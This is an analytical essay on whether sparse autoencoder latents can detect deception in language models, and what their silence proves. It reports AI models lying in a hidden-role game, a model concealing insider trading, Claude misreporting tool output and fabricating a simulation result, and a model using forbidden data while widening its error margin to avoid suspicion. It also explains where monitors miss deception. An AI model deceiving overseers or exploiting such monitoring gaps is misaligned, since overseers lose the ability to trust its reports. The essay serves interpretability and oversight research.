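For the first question, the researchers searched the Gemma Scope labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they name did not fire in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only latent 5665, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The paper gives no firing rates, so readers can't calculate the latents' recall from it.

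It also gives no comparison with honest answers in the same game. The prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so the one latent that seemed to work, a secrecy latent, may have been detecting the setting rather than lies.

The four latents also did not fire on selected examples from earlier work by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader and hid its use of inside information from its managers. In these examples, Gemma was processing lies written by GPT-4. A latent could miss those lies but fire when Gemma itself lies, or the reverse.

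### Turning the latents up and down

In the second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering it, which means changing a latent's activation while the model writes. They used a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, where −1 suppresses a latent completely and +1 sets it to its maximum.

No single latent returned by the search for deception made the model honest when turned all the way down. The model lied with the latent "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at both its lowest and highest settings. The dashboard used to adjust the latents did work on simpler concepts, since turning down a latent for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

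There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but left the text barely coherent. Turning up a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies. Turning up the latent labeled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise produced honest answers, which suggests that at least one of the labeled latents is related to lying.

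The steering failures are hard to interpret, partly because the paper's named examples of silent latents come from Gemma, while the steering was on Llama. Even if the Llama latents were also silent during the lies, the interpretation would depend on what a setting of −1 did, which is unclear from the paper. If the dashboard set a latent's activation to zero, this would do nothing to a latent that was already off, and the experiment would add no new information. If it subtracted the latent's decoder direction from the model's activations, it should also have removed some of the same direction when an absorbing latent supplied it, so a failure to stop the lie would be some evidence against absorption.

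### What separated the insider-trading responses

The third experiment had a more positive result. DeLeeuw and colleagues assembled 149 insider-trading prompts from Scheurer and colleagues' material and sorted Llama 70B's responses into "engagement" (the model made the trade), "helpful" (it found the trade but didn't make it) and "refusal" (everything else). They compared the latents' average activations for engagement and refusal, and plotted the responses on a two-dimensional map that places similar activation patterns close together. Engagement and refusal formed visibly separate clusters with both SAEs.

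The abstract describes this as separating deceptive from compliant responses. But the groups differ by whether the model made a trade, which it can do without lying. For the 8B model, the latents that differed most were "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". An order to buy shares has a quantity, and a refusal usually doesn't, so latents like these could separate the groups without tracking honesty or ethics. The researchers also don't report accuracy on new prompts.

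The experiment fits the earlier finding that classifiers do better with all latents than with one or a few. But it is weak evidence that an unlabelled set of latents can detect deception, because nobody checked whether the same pattern separates a lie from an honest answer.

### Why the deception latents may have stayed off

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the model may produce strategic lies through a computation spread over many latents. Absorption and overly narrow latents are also possible explanations.

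| Explanation | What would be happening during the lie | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption | A specific latent, perhaps for denying an accusation, fires and adds the deception direction | Measuring how much of a deception probe's direction each active latent adds |
| Wrong label | The latent responds to something else, such as words for lying | Running the latent on new texts that fit its label |
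| Narrow latent | The latent correctly stays off, because this isn't its kind of deception | Comparing the lie with the latent's activating examples |
| Different representation | The model represents the claim as a move in a game, or spreads the lie over many directions | Testing a dense probe trained on other lies |

The experiment includes none of the four tests, but the labels allow a rough judgement of how narrow the latents are. There is no obvious reason for a latent labelled "misinformation in news contexts" to fire on a speech in a party game. But "falsehoods in political speech" is a fair description of a Fascist leader falsely claiming to be a Liberal before a vote, and "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" are broader still. Narrowness can therefore explain some of the latents' failures to fire, but not all of them if the labels are accurate.

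Inaccurate labels seem at least as likely as absorption. A latent's label comes from the texts that activate it, and many texts that fit the label "deception" describe liars or accuse someone of lying. A lie itself often looks like any other statement. For example, "I am a Liberal" is the same sentence whether or not it is true. A latent that responds to the topic of lying would therefore get a convincing "deception" label but stay inactive during an actual lie.

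The models' written reasoning provides a little evidence about the last explanation. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote plans to win by hiding or denying their role, so they had usable information that the claim was false. The SAE experiments used neither model, and Gemma 2 may represent the game differently.

To train a dense probe on this game, researchers could assign the model the Liberal role in half the games and the Fascist role in the other half, then keep only the answers in which it claims to be Liberal. The wording would be nearly identical in both groups, so a latent or probe could not separate them by topic alone. It might still track only the assigned role, which researchers could check by adding games in which the model admits to being a Fascist.

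The paper's subtitle overstates the results by calling current safety tools "blind". Four latents from one family of SAEs were mostly silent during a lie, and a set of latents chosen by label failed to control another model's lying. This is good evidence that auditors shouldn't choose latents by label and then treat their silence as evidence that a trait is absent, but it doesn't show how many misses absorption caused.

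### Latents as monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic has audited its own models using latents chosen by a method that depends less on labels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published in February, describes an SAE trained about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of examples for a list of concepts, including deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). The researchers used these pairs to identify latents for each concept. They then monitored the latents on a fraction of the transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, and had Claude filter the flagged transcripts.

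In one case, later steps corrected a false alarm. Behavioural tests had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported a tool's output. In one example, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491, but a tool returned 492, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misreporting the result to deceive.

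Anthropic traced which internal features had led to the answer and found a more benign cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that result overrode the tool's output. The deception latents still fired after the model had written the wrong report, and Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't set out to deceive but recognised the discrepancy afterwards. The first suspicion was mostly wrong, but the latents were still useful. If they hadn't fired, nothing in the SAE's output would have prompted the same investigation.

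The SAE came from one snapshot of the model during post-training. The researchers also applied it to other snapshots and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. This is a sensible check on the SAE as a whole, but it doesn't show that the deception latents still fired on the same things, and an SAE with heavy absorption would pass it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a larger version of this monitoring. The researchers added unsafe behaviour and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended, to the list of concepts. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which a latent's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts. The team removed groups in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting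 reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. They filtered the rest for worrying behaviour and read the most worrying groups.

Taking the highest activation means a latent needs to fire strongly only once in a transcript, but the percentile rule can also cause misses. On transcripts similar to the calibration set, each latent flags about 1%, no matter how common the behaviour is. If 3% of the calibration transcripts contained deception, and a latent's highest activation was greater on all of them than on any honest transcript, the threshold would fall among the deceptive transcripts and the monitor would miss about two thirds of similar cases. A calibration set without deception would avoid this problem.

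A threshold this high also discards the weak firings that partial absorption can leave on one kind of deception. Lowering it would catch more of them but give the reviewers many more transcripts to sort through. Even with each latent's threshold at the 99th percentile, 50 latents firing independently would flag 39% of all transcripts.

The monitoring brought one transcript to the researchers' attention because a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model was looking for files about how its task would be scored. In another episode, a latent for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing helped reveal a bug in a training task that had left the model without a tool it needed. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had found, but never used the latents' activations as a training signal. The episodes support the card's conclusion that such monitoring can be useful,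 but they don't provide an estimate of its recall.

### Many narrow latents

The latents in the Mythos Preview card are much more specific than "deception". Besides strategic manipulation, they include "avoiding suspicion", "snooping and stealthy investigation", "security bypass", "theft rationalization" and "just following orders". Several of these latents often fired in the same episode.

In an SAE with so many related latents, any of them could absorb part of a broader concept. They also give auditors more chances to notice deception, because a monitor that includes both a general deception latent and "avoiding suspicion" will still flag a transcript where only the second fires. But it is hard to know which latents to include. If deception resembles spelling, where dozens of latents can absorb a single letter, a short list will miss some cases.

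Anthropic added to its list notable latents that its researchers had seen while investigating individual transcripts. This can fill a gap caused by absorption, because researchers can add a latent that fires in a known case, whatever its label. But it works only for kinds of behaviour that someone has already found. Similarly, the contrasting pairs can reveal only latents that respond to the kinds of deception they contain.

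These transcripts are also evidence against a purely pessimistic reading of the lying game. In one coding session, latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired while the model planned to work around a restriction, although its text didn't mention any of these concepts. So some latents can track what a model is doing even when its text doesn't reveal it.

Part of the difference from the lying game may come from how the researchers chose the latents. DeLeeuw and colleagues named their latents in advance and then checked whether they fired. In its case studies, Anthropic started with transcripts it already knew were worrying and looked at which latents were active. Finding a relevant latent among all the active ones is much easier than predicting which one will fire. The large-scale monitor is a fairer comparison because its latents were in place before the transcripts came in, but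 it too reports only the cases in which they fired.

Anthropic's steering experiments suggest another reason for caution about the failures on Llama. The researchers steered a latent for unsafe and risky code that had been active while the model overstepped its permissions. Turning it down made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, but turning it up also reduced the unwanted behaviour, because the model began to refuse. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. An experiment that tested only the two extremes could miss such an effect. The effects of individual latents also often changed during post-training, so a latent tested on one snapshot may work differently on the next.

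In one Mythos Preview episode, Anthropic also took the absence of worrying latents as a sign that the model had acted by accident.

### Changes later in 2026

In June, Anthropic's interpretability team described how it usually works with latents. The researchers find transcripts with worrying behaviour, identify important latents that are active in them, and reuse those latents, for example to monitor other transcripts. They called the process unwieldy because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, and many of the latents track syntax or particular words.

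As a remedy, the team proposed averaging the activation vectors over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In a test on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model judge preferred the new latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. Matching latents to the correct turn out of ten was less accurate with the new latents (74%) than with ordinary ones (95%). Averaging makes transcripts easier to read, but it may cause new misses, because a concept that appears on 5 of 500 tokens contributes only a hundredth of its usual strength to the average. The team did not report recall.

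Later system cards use other methods for some of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) measures evaluation awareness with three directions, each calculated from the difference between the model's activations on contrasting prompts. Such a direction works like a dense probe, so a more specific latent can't take over inputs that the direction should detect.

The same card describes a search for signs that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded without saying so. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and chose 50 random tokens from each. They analyzed these tokens with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a written description. They found unprompted, unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of episodes.

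Anthropic warns that the true rate could be higher, partly because the method samples so few tokens. If the awareness appeared on 1% of an episode's tokens, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 39% of the time. Sampling is a separate cause of misses from absorption, and the researchers could identify it in advance because they had chosen the sample size.

By September, this tool had replaced latents in the main analysis of model internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator, itself a Claude model, that reads a transcript together with written descriptions of the model's activations and looks for places where the descriptions differ from what the model wrote. In one coding session, the model claimed to have run a simulation, but the descriptions indicated that it was inventing the result. Anthropic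 had used the same approach for Claude Opus 5 in July.

The change also affects how a transcript can be missed. The Mythos Preview monitor used latents to select which transcripts the researchers would see. In the September analysis, Anthropic applied the investigator to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A silent latent can no longer exclude a transcript at the selection stage, but deception that leaves no trace in the model's visible behaviour would never reach the investigator.

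## What follows when no latent fires

People draw at least three different conclusions when a latent doesn't fire. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" stays off throughout a transcript. One reader concludes that the transcript contains no deception. Another, who has run the latent over a great deal of text and never seen it fire, concludes that the model has no concept of deception. A third accepts that the model has the concept but concludes that it didn't affect the model's behavior in this transcript. These claims of absence each need different evidence.

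| Absence claim | What would refute it | Evidence needed besides silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input doesn't contain the concept | An instance in the text, even one that the model overlooked | The latent's recall on inputs of this kind |
| The model doesn't know the concept | One task on which the model relies on it | Failure on tests that the model was trying to pass, and a reason to expect a latent for the concept if the model knew it |
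| The model knows the concept but doesn't use it here | An effect of the concept on this output | An intervention that removes the concept's direction and leaves the output unchanged |

The word "short" is a counterexample to all three for the concept "starts with S". Latent 6510 does not fire on it, even though the word starts with S, the model can spell it, and the letter's direction affects the model's answer.

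A dense probe can't show whether the model uses a concept, because an activation vector can contain information that has no effect on the output. Chanin and colleagues therefore needed ablations as well as a probe. An SAE also takes its input from only one place in the network. The one Anthropic trained for Claude Mythos Preview uses a layer about two thirds of the way through, so it could miss a concept that the model used in earlier layers and that had faded by then.

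### How far silence lowers the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input has the concept even though the latent stayed off:

P(concept | silence) = (1 − r)π / ((1 − r)π + s(1 − π))

Here r is the latent's recall, and π is the probability that the concept is present before checking the latent. The specificity s, in the statistical sense, is the share of inputs without the concept on which the latent stays off. The numerator counts the misses, and the denominator counts all inputs on which the latent is silent.

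Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs have the concept (π = 0.2), and a latent has a specificity of 0.99 and a recall of 0.8. The latent stays off on 792 of the 800 inputs without the concept and on 40 of the 200 with it. Of the 832 inputs where it stays off, 40 have the concept, or 4.8%.

| Recall | Probability of the concept after silence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.2% |
| 0.5 | 11.2% |
| 0.8 | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.2% |
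| 0.99 | 0.3% |

With a recall of zero, silence leaves the probability where it was. (It even rises slightly, because the only inputs that leave the silent group are eight false alarms.)

A latent's firing is much stronger evidence than its silence. With recall r = 0.8 and specificity s = 0.99, a firing multiplies the odds that the concept is present by r/(1 − s), or 80, while silence multiplies them by (1 − r)/s, or about 0.2. Specificity hardly affects the strength of silence as evidence. At a base rate of 20%, lowering s from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the probability that the concept is present despite silence only from 4.8% to 5.3%. The usual inspection of activating examples can therefore make someone confident about a latent's firings while giving them almost no information about its silences.

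A low probability after silence can also mislead when the concept is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 contains deception, an auditor with a latent that never detects it can truthfully say that a transcript where the latent doesn't fire is 99.9% likely to be free of deception, but this was just as likely before the auditor checked the latent. Silence is informative only to the extent that it changes the probability.

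In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks a stricter question: when can a measurement prove an absence? If a probe gives the same reading for two internal states that a model can produce, the reading can't show which one occurred. The general latent in the two-feature example has this problem, since it gives zero both for an empty input and for f₀ + f₁. A latent with 99% recall also gives zero for some inputs with the concept and some without it, so its silence can't prove that the concept is absent, but it is still strong evidence.

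### When the average recall doesn't apply

The recall r has to be estimated from inputs like the one in question. Suppose that 20% of a model's coding transcripts contain deception, and that on those transcripts more specific latents always fire in place of the general deception latent. The general latent's recall on coding transcripts is then zero, so its failure to fire leaves the probability of deception at 20%. Using its average recall of 80% would instead give about 5%.

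The average is correct for a transcript drawn at random from the mixture it was measured on. But an auditor usually knows more about the transcript, for example that it involves code or is in Serbian, and whether the latent works may depend on that.

Suppose the latent stays off in 50 coding transcripts, and consider three hypotheses about the model:

| Hypothesis | Chance of silence in one transcript | Chance of silence in all 50 |
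| --- | --- | --- |
| It never deceives while coding | 99.0% | 61% |
| It deceives in 20% of transcripts, and the latent's recall on them is 80% | 83.2% | 0.01% |
| It deceives in 20% of transcripts, and the latent's recall on them is zero | 99.2% | 67% |

The 50 silent transcripts nearly rule out deception that the latent could detect, but no number of silent transcripts would be evidence against deception that it can't detect. To tell an honest model from a deceptive one that the latent misses, the auditor needs another source of evidence about the latent's recall.

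An obvious response is to check more latents, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same instances. If each latent fires on 40% of the concept's instances and their misses are independent, a few latents together will catch most instances. Each latent would also have 40% recall if all of them missed the same fifth of the instances and each caught half of the rest, but then adding latents could never raise their combined recall above 80%.

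| Latents checked | Joint recall, independent misses | Joint recall, shared gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 80% |

Even with a hundred latents, if they all missed the same inputs, the probability that the concept was present when none fired would still be about 5% on average, assuming the specificity of the whole set stayed at 0.99. For an input known to be one they all miss, it would be 20%.

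Mahran states the general rule that an added monitor helps only if it distinguishes two inputs that no existing monitor distinguishes, so two monitors that make the same distinctions are in effect one. To improve a set of latents, a new one must therefore fire on instances where all the others are off.

Absorption is a reason to expect general deception latents to miss the same inputs. When a specific latent already adds the deception direction, any other latent that also added it would make the reconstruction overshoot, so training favours turning off every general latent on those inputs. A hundred latents found by searching for words like "dishonesty" could all stay off at once, and the deception direction could come from a single latent with an unrelated label.

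### An over-broad database query

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic drew a conclusion from latents that did not fire. An early version of the model was told not to access certain database records, which held the answer it was supposed to work out. While it was tracking down a separate bug, one of its queries matched too many records and returned the answer. The model submitted this answer without disclosing its source, and gave it a wider margin of error to avoid suspicion. About the query itself, Anthropic wrote that "no concerning features were active, suggesting that this was genuinely accidental" ("features" here means latents).

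Some evidence supports this. As soon as the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for possessing privileged information fired strongly. Another, labelled "point of no return", fired where the model observed that it now had the data. So the SAE had latents for closely related concepts, and they worked on this model in this session. That rules out some simple explanations for why no such latent fired earlier, such as the SAE having no latents for cheating. A separate tool that turns activation vectors into written descriptions also produced the words "I accidentally saw the answer", although the card warns that this tool can invent details.

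The card doesn't report how often the same latents fire when a model writes such a query on purpose. A latent for possessing privileged information wouldn't be expected to fire before the model has any, so its later activity is little evidence of whether it would have detected a plan to get some. The card also doesn't list which latents counted as concerning. If a latent with a harmless label, such as one for broad search terms, had absorbed part of the relevant direction, a reader looking for worrying labels would have missed it.

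Suppose a deliberate query and an accident seem equally likely before the latents are checked, and the latents stay off in 99% of accidents. If they fire in 80% of deliberate cases, their silence lowers the probability of a deliberate query from 50% to 17%. If they fire in only 30%, their silence lowers it to 41%. The card gives no basis for choosing between the 80% and 30% firing rates.

A strategic-manipulation latent fired during a deliberate search for grading files, but Anthropic found that transcript because the latent fired. So this episode can't show how many deliberate searches the latent misses either.

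Later in the database episode, when the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, the latents for "theft rationalization" and "just following orders" fired. Anthropic took this to mean that the model regarded the explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. The excuse may have concerned the model's use of the answer rather than the query, but these firings hardly support the accident reading.

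I think an accident is still the more likely explanation, mostly because the model was working on an unrelated bug when it wrote the query. The fact that the latents did not fire is weaker evidence for this than the card's wording implies. Running the same latents on 20 or 30 deliberate queries would give at least a rough estimate of r.

The card words a similar finding about another session more carefully. The model searched a running program's memory for credentials, and Anthropic reported that its tools gave no clear evidence that the model knew this was explicitly wrong, which leaves open whether it did know.

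### The London boroughs that had no latent

A model can know about something even when a search of its SAE finds no latent for it. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest SAE, with 34 million latents, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find a concept's latent, they gave the model a short phrase naming the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label specifically indicated the concept. A borough could therefore fail this search because it had no latent, because its latent ranked below the top five, or because the label was poor. Absorption is another possible cause, but the result can be explained without it.

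The search can be treated as a detector of knowledge with a recall of 0.6. If it never finds a latent for something the model doesn't know, a failed search should lower someone's confidence that the model knows a concept from 90% to only 78%, or from 50% to 29%.

These figures are also averages, and whether a concept has a latent depends strongly on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found latents for nearly all the common concepts but not for most of the rare ones. The chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. For the largest SAE, which had about 12 million such latents, that was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. The team estimated that an SAE would need about a billion such latents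 to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

A missing latent would therefore be informative for a common metal, but not for some unusual way of deceiving a supervisor, which is presumably rare in the training text. The reconstruction can also still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

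Behavioural tests are the more direct way to assess a model's knowledge, but failure on them isn't conclusive either. Mahran proves that a model that draws at least as many distinctions as a weaker one can, in principle, imitate it exactly, in which case no behavioural test can tell the two apart. A failed test is therefore evidence that the model lacks the knowledge only if we assume it was performing as well as it could.

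### Latents that fire on the unknown

A latent that fires when a model doesn't know something is better evidence of ignorance than a latent that stays off. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such latents in Google's Gemma 2 models, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for latents that, for all four types, fired much more often on unknown entities than on known ones.

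The latent that best detects unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B fires on the names of an invented basketball player, "Wilson Brown", and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". To test whether this latent affects behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added its decoder direction to the activations of the chat version of the model. The model then refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and the same change could make it refuse a question about a famous player. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in this direction, refusals fell sharply.

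Networks can represent an absence in simpler settings too. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a small image classifier in which one output responds to the absence of a green pixel.

Such a unit helps because the claim depends on its precision, which can be checked on activating examples, rather than on its recall. But Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, since a model can guess a fact or fail to recall one it has learned. The unknown-entity latent can also miss unfamiliar entities, so when it doesn't fire, that doesn't prove the model knows the answer.

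### Another SAE may not be silent

Whether a concept has a latent can depend on the SAE's width. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their SAE with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. Near the San Francisco latents, the two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents that had no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

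*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests such differences by moving latents between SAEs. If adding a latent from a wider SAE improves a narrower SAE's reconstruction, the narrower SAE was missing some information. In one test on GPT-2 small, latents usually improved reconstruction if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the narrower SAE.

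A wider SAE isn't always the better detector, though. The same paper gives the example of images with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination. It could describe a blue square with one active latent instead of two, which is why it might learn combinations, but it would have no latent for "blue". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recommends trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

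SAEs of the same width can also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two runs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. On the smaller Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42%, and across nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these latents had convincing labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

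Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and then check that the model "will never lie". An interpretable latent that turns up in one run but not the next is a problem for that plan, because a list from any single run may be incomplete.

Later work is more reassuring about the most important latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so different runs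 seem to divide up the same information differently.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) also reaches a fairly optimistic conclusion. It pairs the latents of two runs, averages the cosine similarity of each pair's decoder directions, and proposes that researchers routinely report this score. Top-k SAEs reached about 0.80. That figure isn't comparable with the 30% and 42%, which are shares of latents that pass a cutoff on both encoder and decoder directions.

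However, the scores from Gerasimov and colleagues and Song and colleagues use only decoder directions, and absorption can leave a general latent's decoder direction unchanged. A "deception" latent could therefore look perfectly stable across runs but miss different transcripts in each run.

A second SAE is a good safeguard when the first happened not to learn a latent, but it helps less with absorption, which comes from the training objective and may well leave the same gap in both runs. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason runs differ, because allowing more active latents normally reduces absorption but made their runs less alike.

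### The minimum report for an absence claim

A report that infers absence from silence should contain at least the following:

- **The claim.** Whether the concept is supposed to be missing from the input, unknown to the model or unused here, and whether the claim covers a token, a transcript or the model as a whole.
- **The detector.** The SAE, its layer, the model version, every latent on the list and its threshold. The researchers should have fixed these before looking at the inputs in question.
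- **Joint recall.** The share of known instances on which at least one listed latent fires, for each relevant kind of input separately, with the number of instances tested.
- **The calculation.** The specificity of the whole list, the prior, and the probability of the concept before and after silence.
- **Other detectors.** What a dense probe gives on the same activation vectors, and whether an SAE with another width or random seed is also silent.
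- **Evidence about the model.** For "doesn't know", behavioural tests and the effort made to get the model's best performance. For "doesn't use", the effect of removing the concept's direction.

The recall test can be small. To lower a prior of 20% to 1% when it doesn't fire, a detector with a specificity of 0.99 needs a recall of at least 96%. If it catches all of 75 randomly chosen instances, one can be 95% confident that its recall is that high. But each kind of input needs its own sample of about 75. If more specific latents fire in place of the detector on a kind that makes up 1% of the concept's instances, a mixed sample of 75 has a 47% chance of including none of that kind, in which case the test will miss the gap.

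Researchers who don't have these numbers can still report the observation itself, that none of the listed latents passed its threshold on these inputs.

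## Finding the gaps and closing them

When a specific latent absorbs a concept, it still adds the concept's direction to the SAE's reconstruction, so someone who knows that direction can recover the concept without retraining the SAE.

### Adding up every latent's contribution

Let p be the concept's direction, with length 1, usually taken from a dense probe. Latent j adds its decoder direction d_j, multiplied by its activation z_j, to the reconstruction, so its contribution along p is z_j (d_j · p). The decoder read-out is the sum of these contributions over all latents:

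score(x) = Σ_j z_j(x) (d_j · p)

In the two-feature example, p is f₀. On the input f₀ + f₁, the general latent is off. The specific latent fires at √2, and its decoder direction (f₀ + f₁)/√2 has a component of 1/√2 along f₀, so it contributes √2 × 1/√2 = 1, the same as the general latent contributes on f₀ alone. With a threshold of 0.5, recall rises from 80% to 100%.

The sum equals (Σ_j z_j d_j) · p, where Σ_j z_j d_j is the reconstruction â without its constant b_dec. The read-out is therefore the projection of the reconstruction on p, up to a constant. Anyone who has p can also project the original activation vector on it. Apart from the constant, the two scores differ only by the reconstruction error along p, so the read-out amounts to a dense probe on a lossy copy of the vector. DeepMind's harmful-intent probes did worse on such copies, especially for unfamiliar prompts.

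The read-out is more useful for explaining a score than for detection, because it lists which latents supplied the concept's direction and how much each one added. However, the user loses the simple explanation that one labelled latent fired. For "short", the largest contribution comes from a latent whose label doesn't mention the letter S.

The read-out can also produce false positives. Suppose that f₁ sometimes occurs without f₀, which it never does in the original example:

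| Input | General latent's contribution | Specific latent's contribution | Read-out | Dense probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f₀ + f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the last input, the specific latent adds f₀ even though the concept is absent. This is a realistic worry because about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents in the spelling data don't start with the letter. In a larger SAE, other active latents may have negative components along p that cancel the extra f₀. A user who sums only the few largest positive contributions to keep the explanation short leaves out these negative contributions.

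### Using the contributions to find absorbed misses

To find which latents absorbed a concept, one can run the dense probe over a large text, keep the tokens where the probe fires but the general latent is off, and rank the other latents by their contributions on those tokens. Karvonen and colleagues use the same quantities in SAEBench, where the A in the absorption score is the sum of the read-out terms over the absorbing latents and M is the sum over the main latents.

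The procedure uses 80% of the English-letter tokens in the model's vocabulary to find each letter's probe direction and main latents, and the other 20% to calculate the score. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, it takes 26 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card, after 33 minutes of preparation that can be reused for other SAEs.

The benchmark has settings for how closely an absorbing latent must match the probe direction, how much of the direction the absorbing latents must supply, and how many latents may count. The default values impose no real limit on any of these, so any other latent with a positive contribution, however small, counts as absorbing. The benchmark ignores negative contributions.

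This probably explains why two studies of the same collection of SAEs disagree. Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores of all the designs. Zhang and colleagues, who required a latent to supply at least 40% of the direction, found little absorption in ReLU SAEs and much more in some Top-k ones. An SAE that never learned a latent for a letter, and reconstructs its direction from many small contributions, would score badly under Karvonen and colleagues' rule and well under the 40% rule. The 40% rule is better for a user who wants a few latents to add to a detector.

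### What the weights reveal without labels

Absorption is also visible in the SAE's weights. In the two-feature example, the general latent has the encoder direction f₀ − f₁ and the decoder direction f₀. The cosine between them is 0.71, as it is for the specific latent. Without absorption, both cosines would be 1. If n specific features, all at right angles, completely absorb the general one, the general latent's encoder subtracts all of them and its cosine with the decoder falls to 1/√(1 + n), or 0.5 for three features and 0.3 for ten.

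Anyone can compute these cosines from the weights alone. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for the Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers. The averages for Llama Scope, a similar collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, are much lower.

Llama Scope does not necessarily have more absorption, because an encoder direction also has to avoid responding to unrelated features that overlap with its own. If two feature directions have a cosine of c, an encoder direction that responds to the first but not the second has a cosine of √(1 − c²) with the first. One such adjustment lowers the cosine only slightly, but a latent may need hundreds of them.

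A narrower search looks for pairs of latents that have similar decoder directions but never fire together. The two latents in the example fit this description, but so would two latents in a correct SAE for a model with two features that never occur together and whose directions have a cosine of 0.71. The weights and activations would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the SAE could tell them apart. The search can therefore only identify pairs worth testing. The test is whether the model itself uses the general concept on those inputs, which Chanin and colleagues checked with their ablations for "short".

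### Matryoshka SAEs

The repairs above leave the general latent silent. To make it fire, developers have to change how they train the SAE, and the change with the best evidence is the Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Each training step works as follows:

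1. The encoder computes all latent activations once, and a Top-k rule across the batch keeps the largest.
2. The decoder reconstructs the input from the first 2,048 latents alone and records the error.
3. It adds the latents up to number 6,144 and records the error again, then does the same at 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
4. Training minimises the sum of the five errors.

The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions, so training pushes common, general concepts into them. The two-feature example shows the effect on absorption when only the general latent is in the inner group. On f₀ + f₁, separate latents give an inner reconstruction of f₀ and a squared error of 1. With absorption, the general latent is off, so the inner reconstruction is zero and the squared error is 2. The specific latent can't reduce this error because it isn't in the inner group. Unless the penalty on activity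 is large, the extra error outweighs any reduction in the penalty from absorption.

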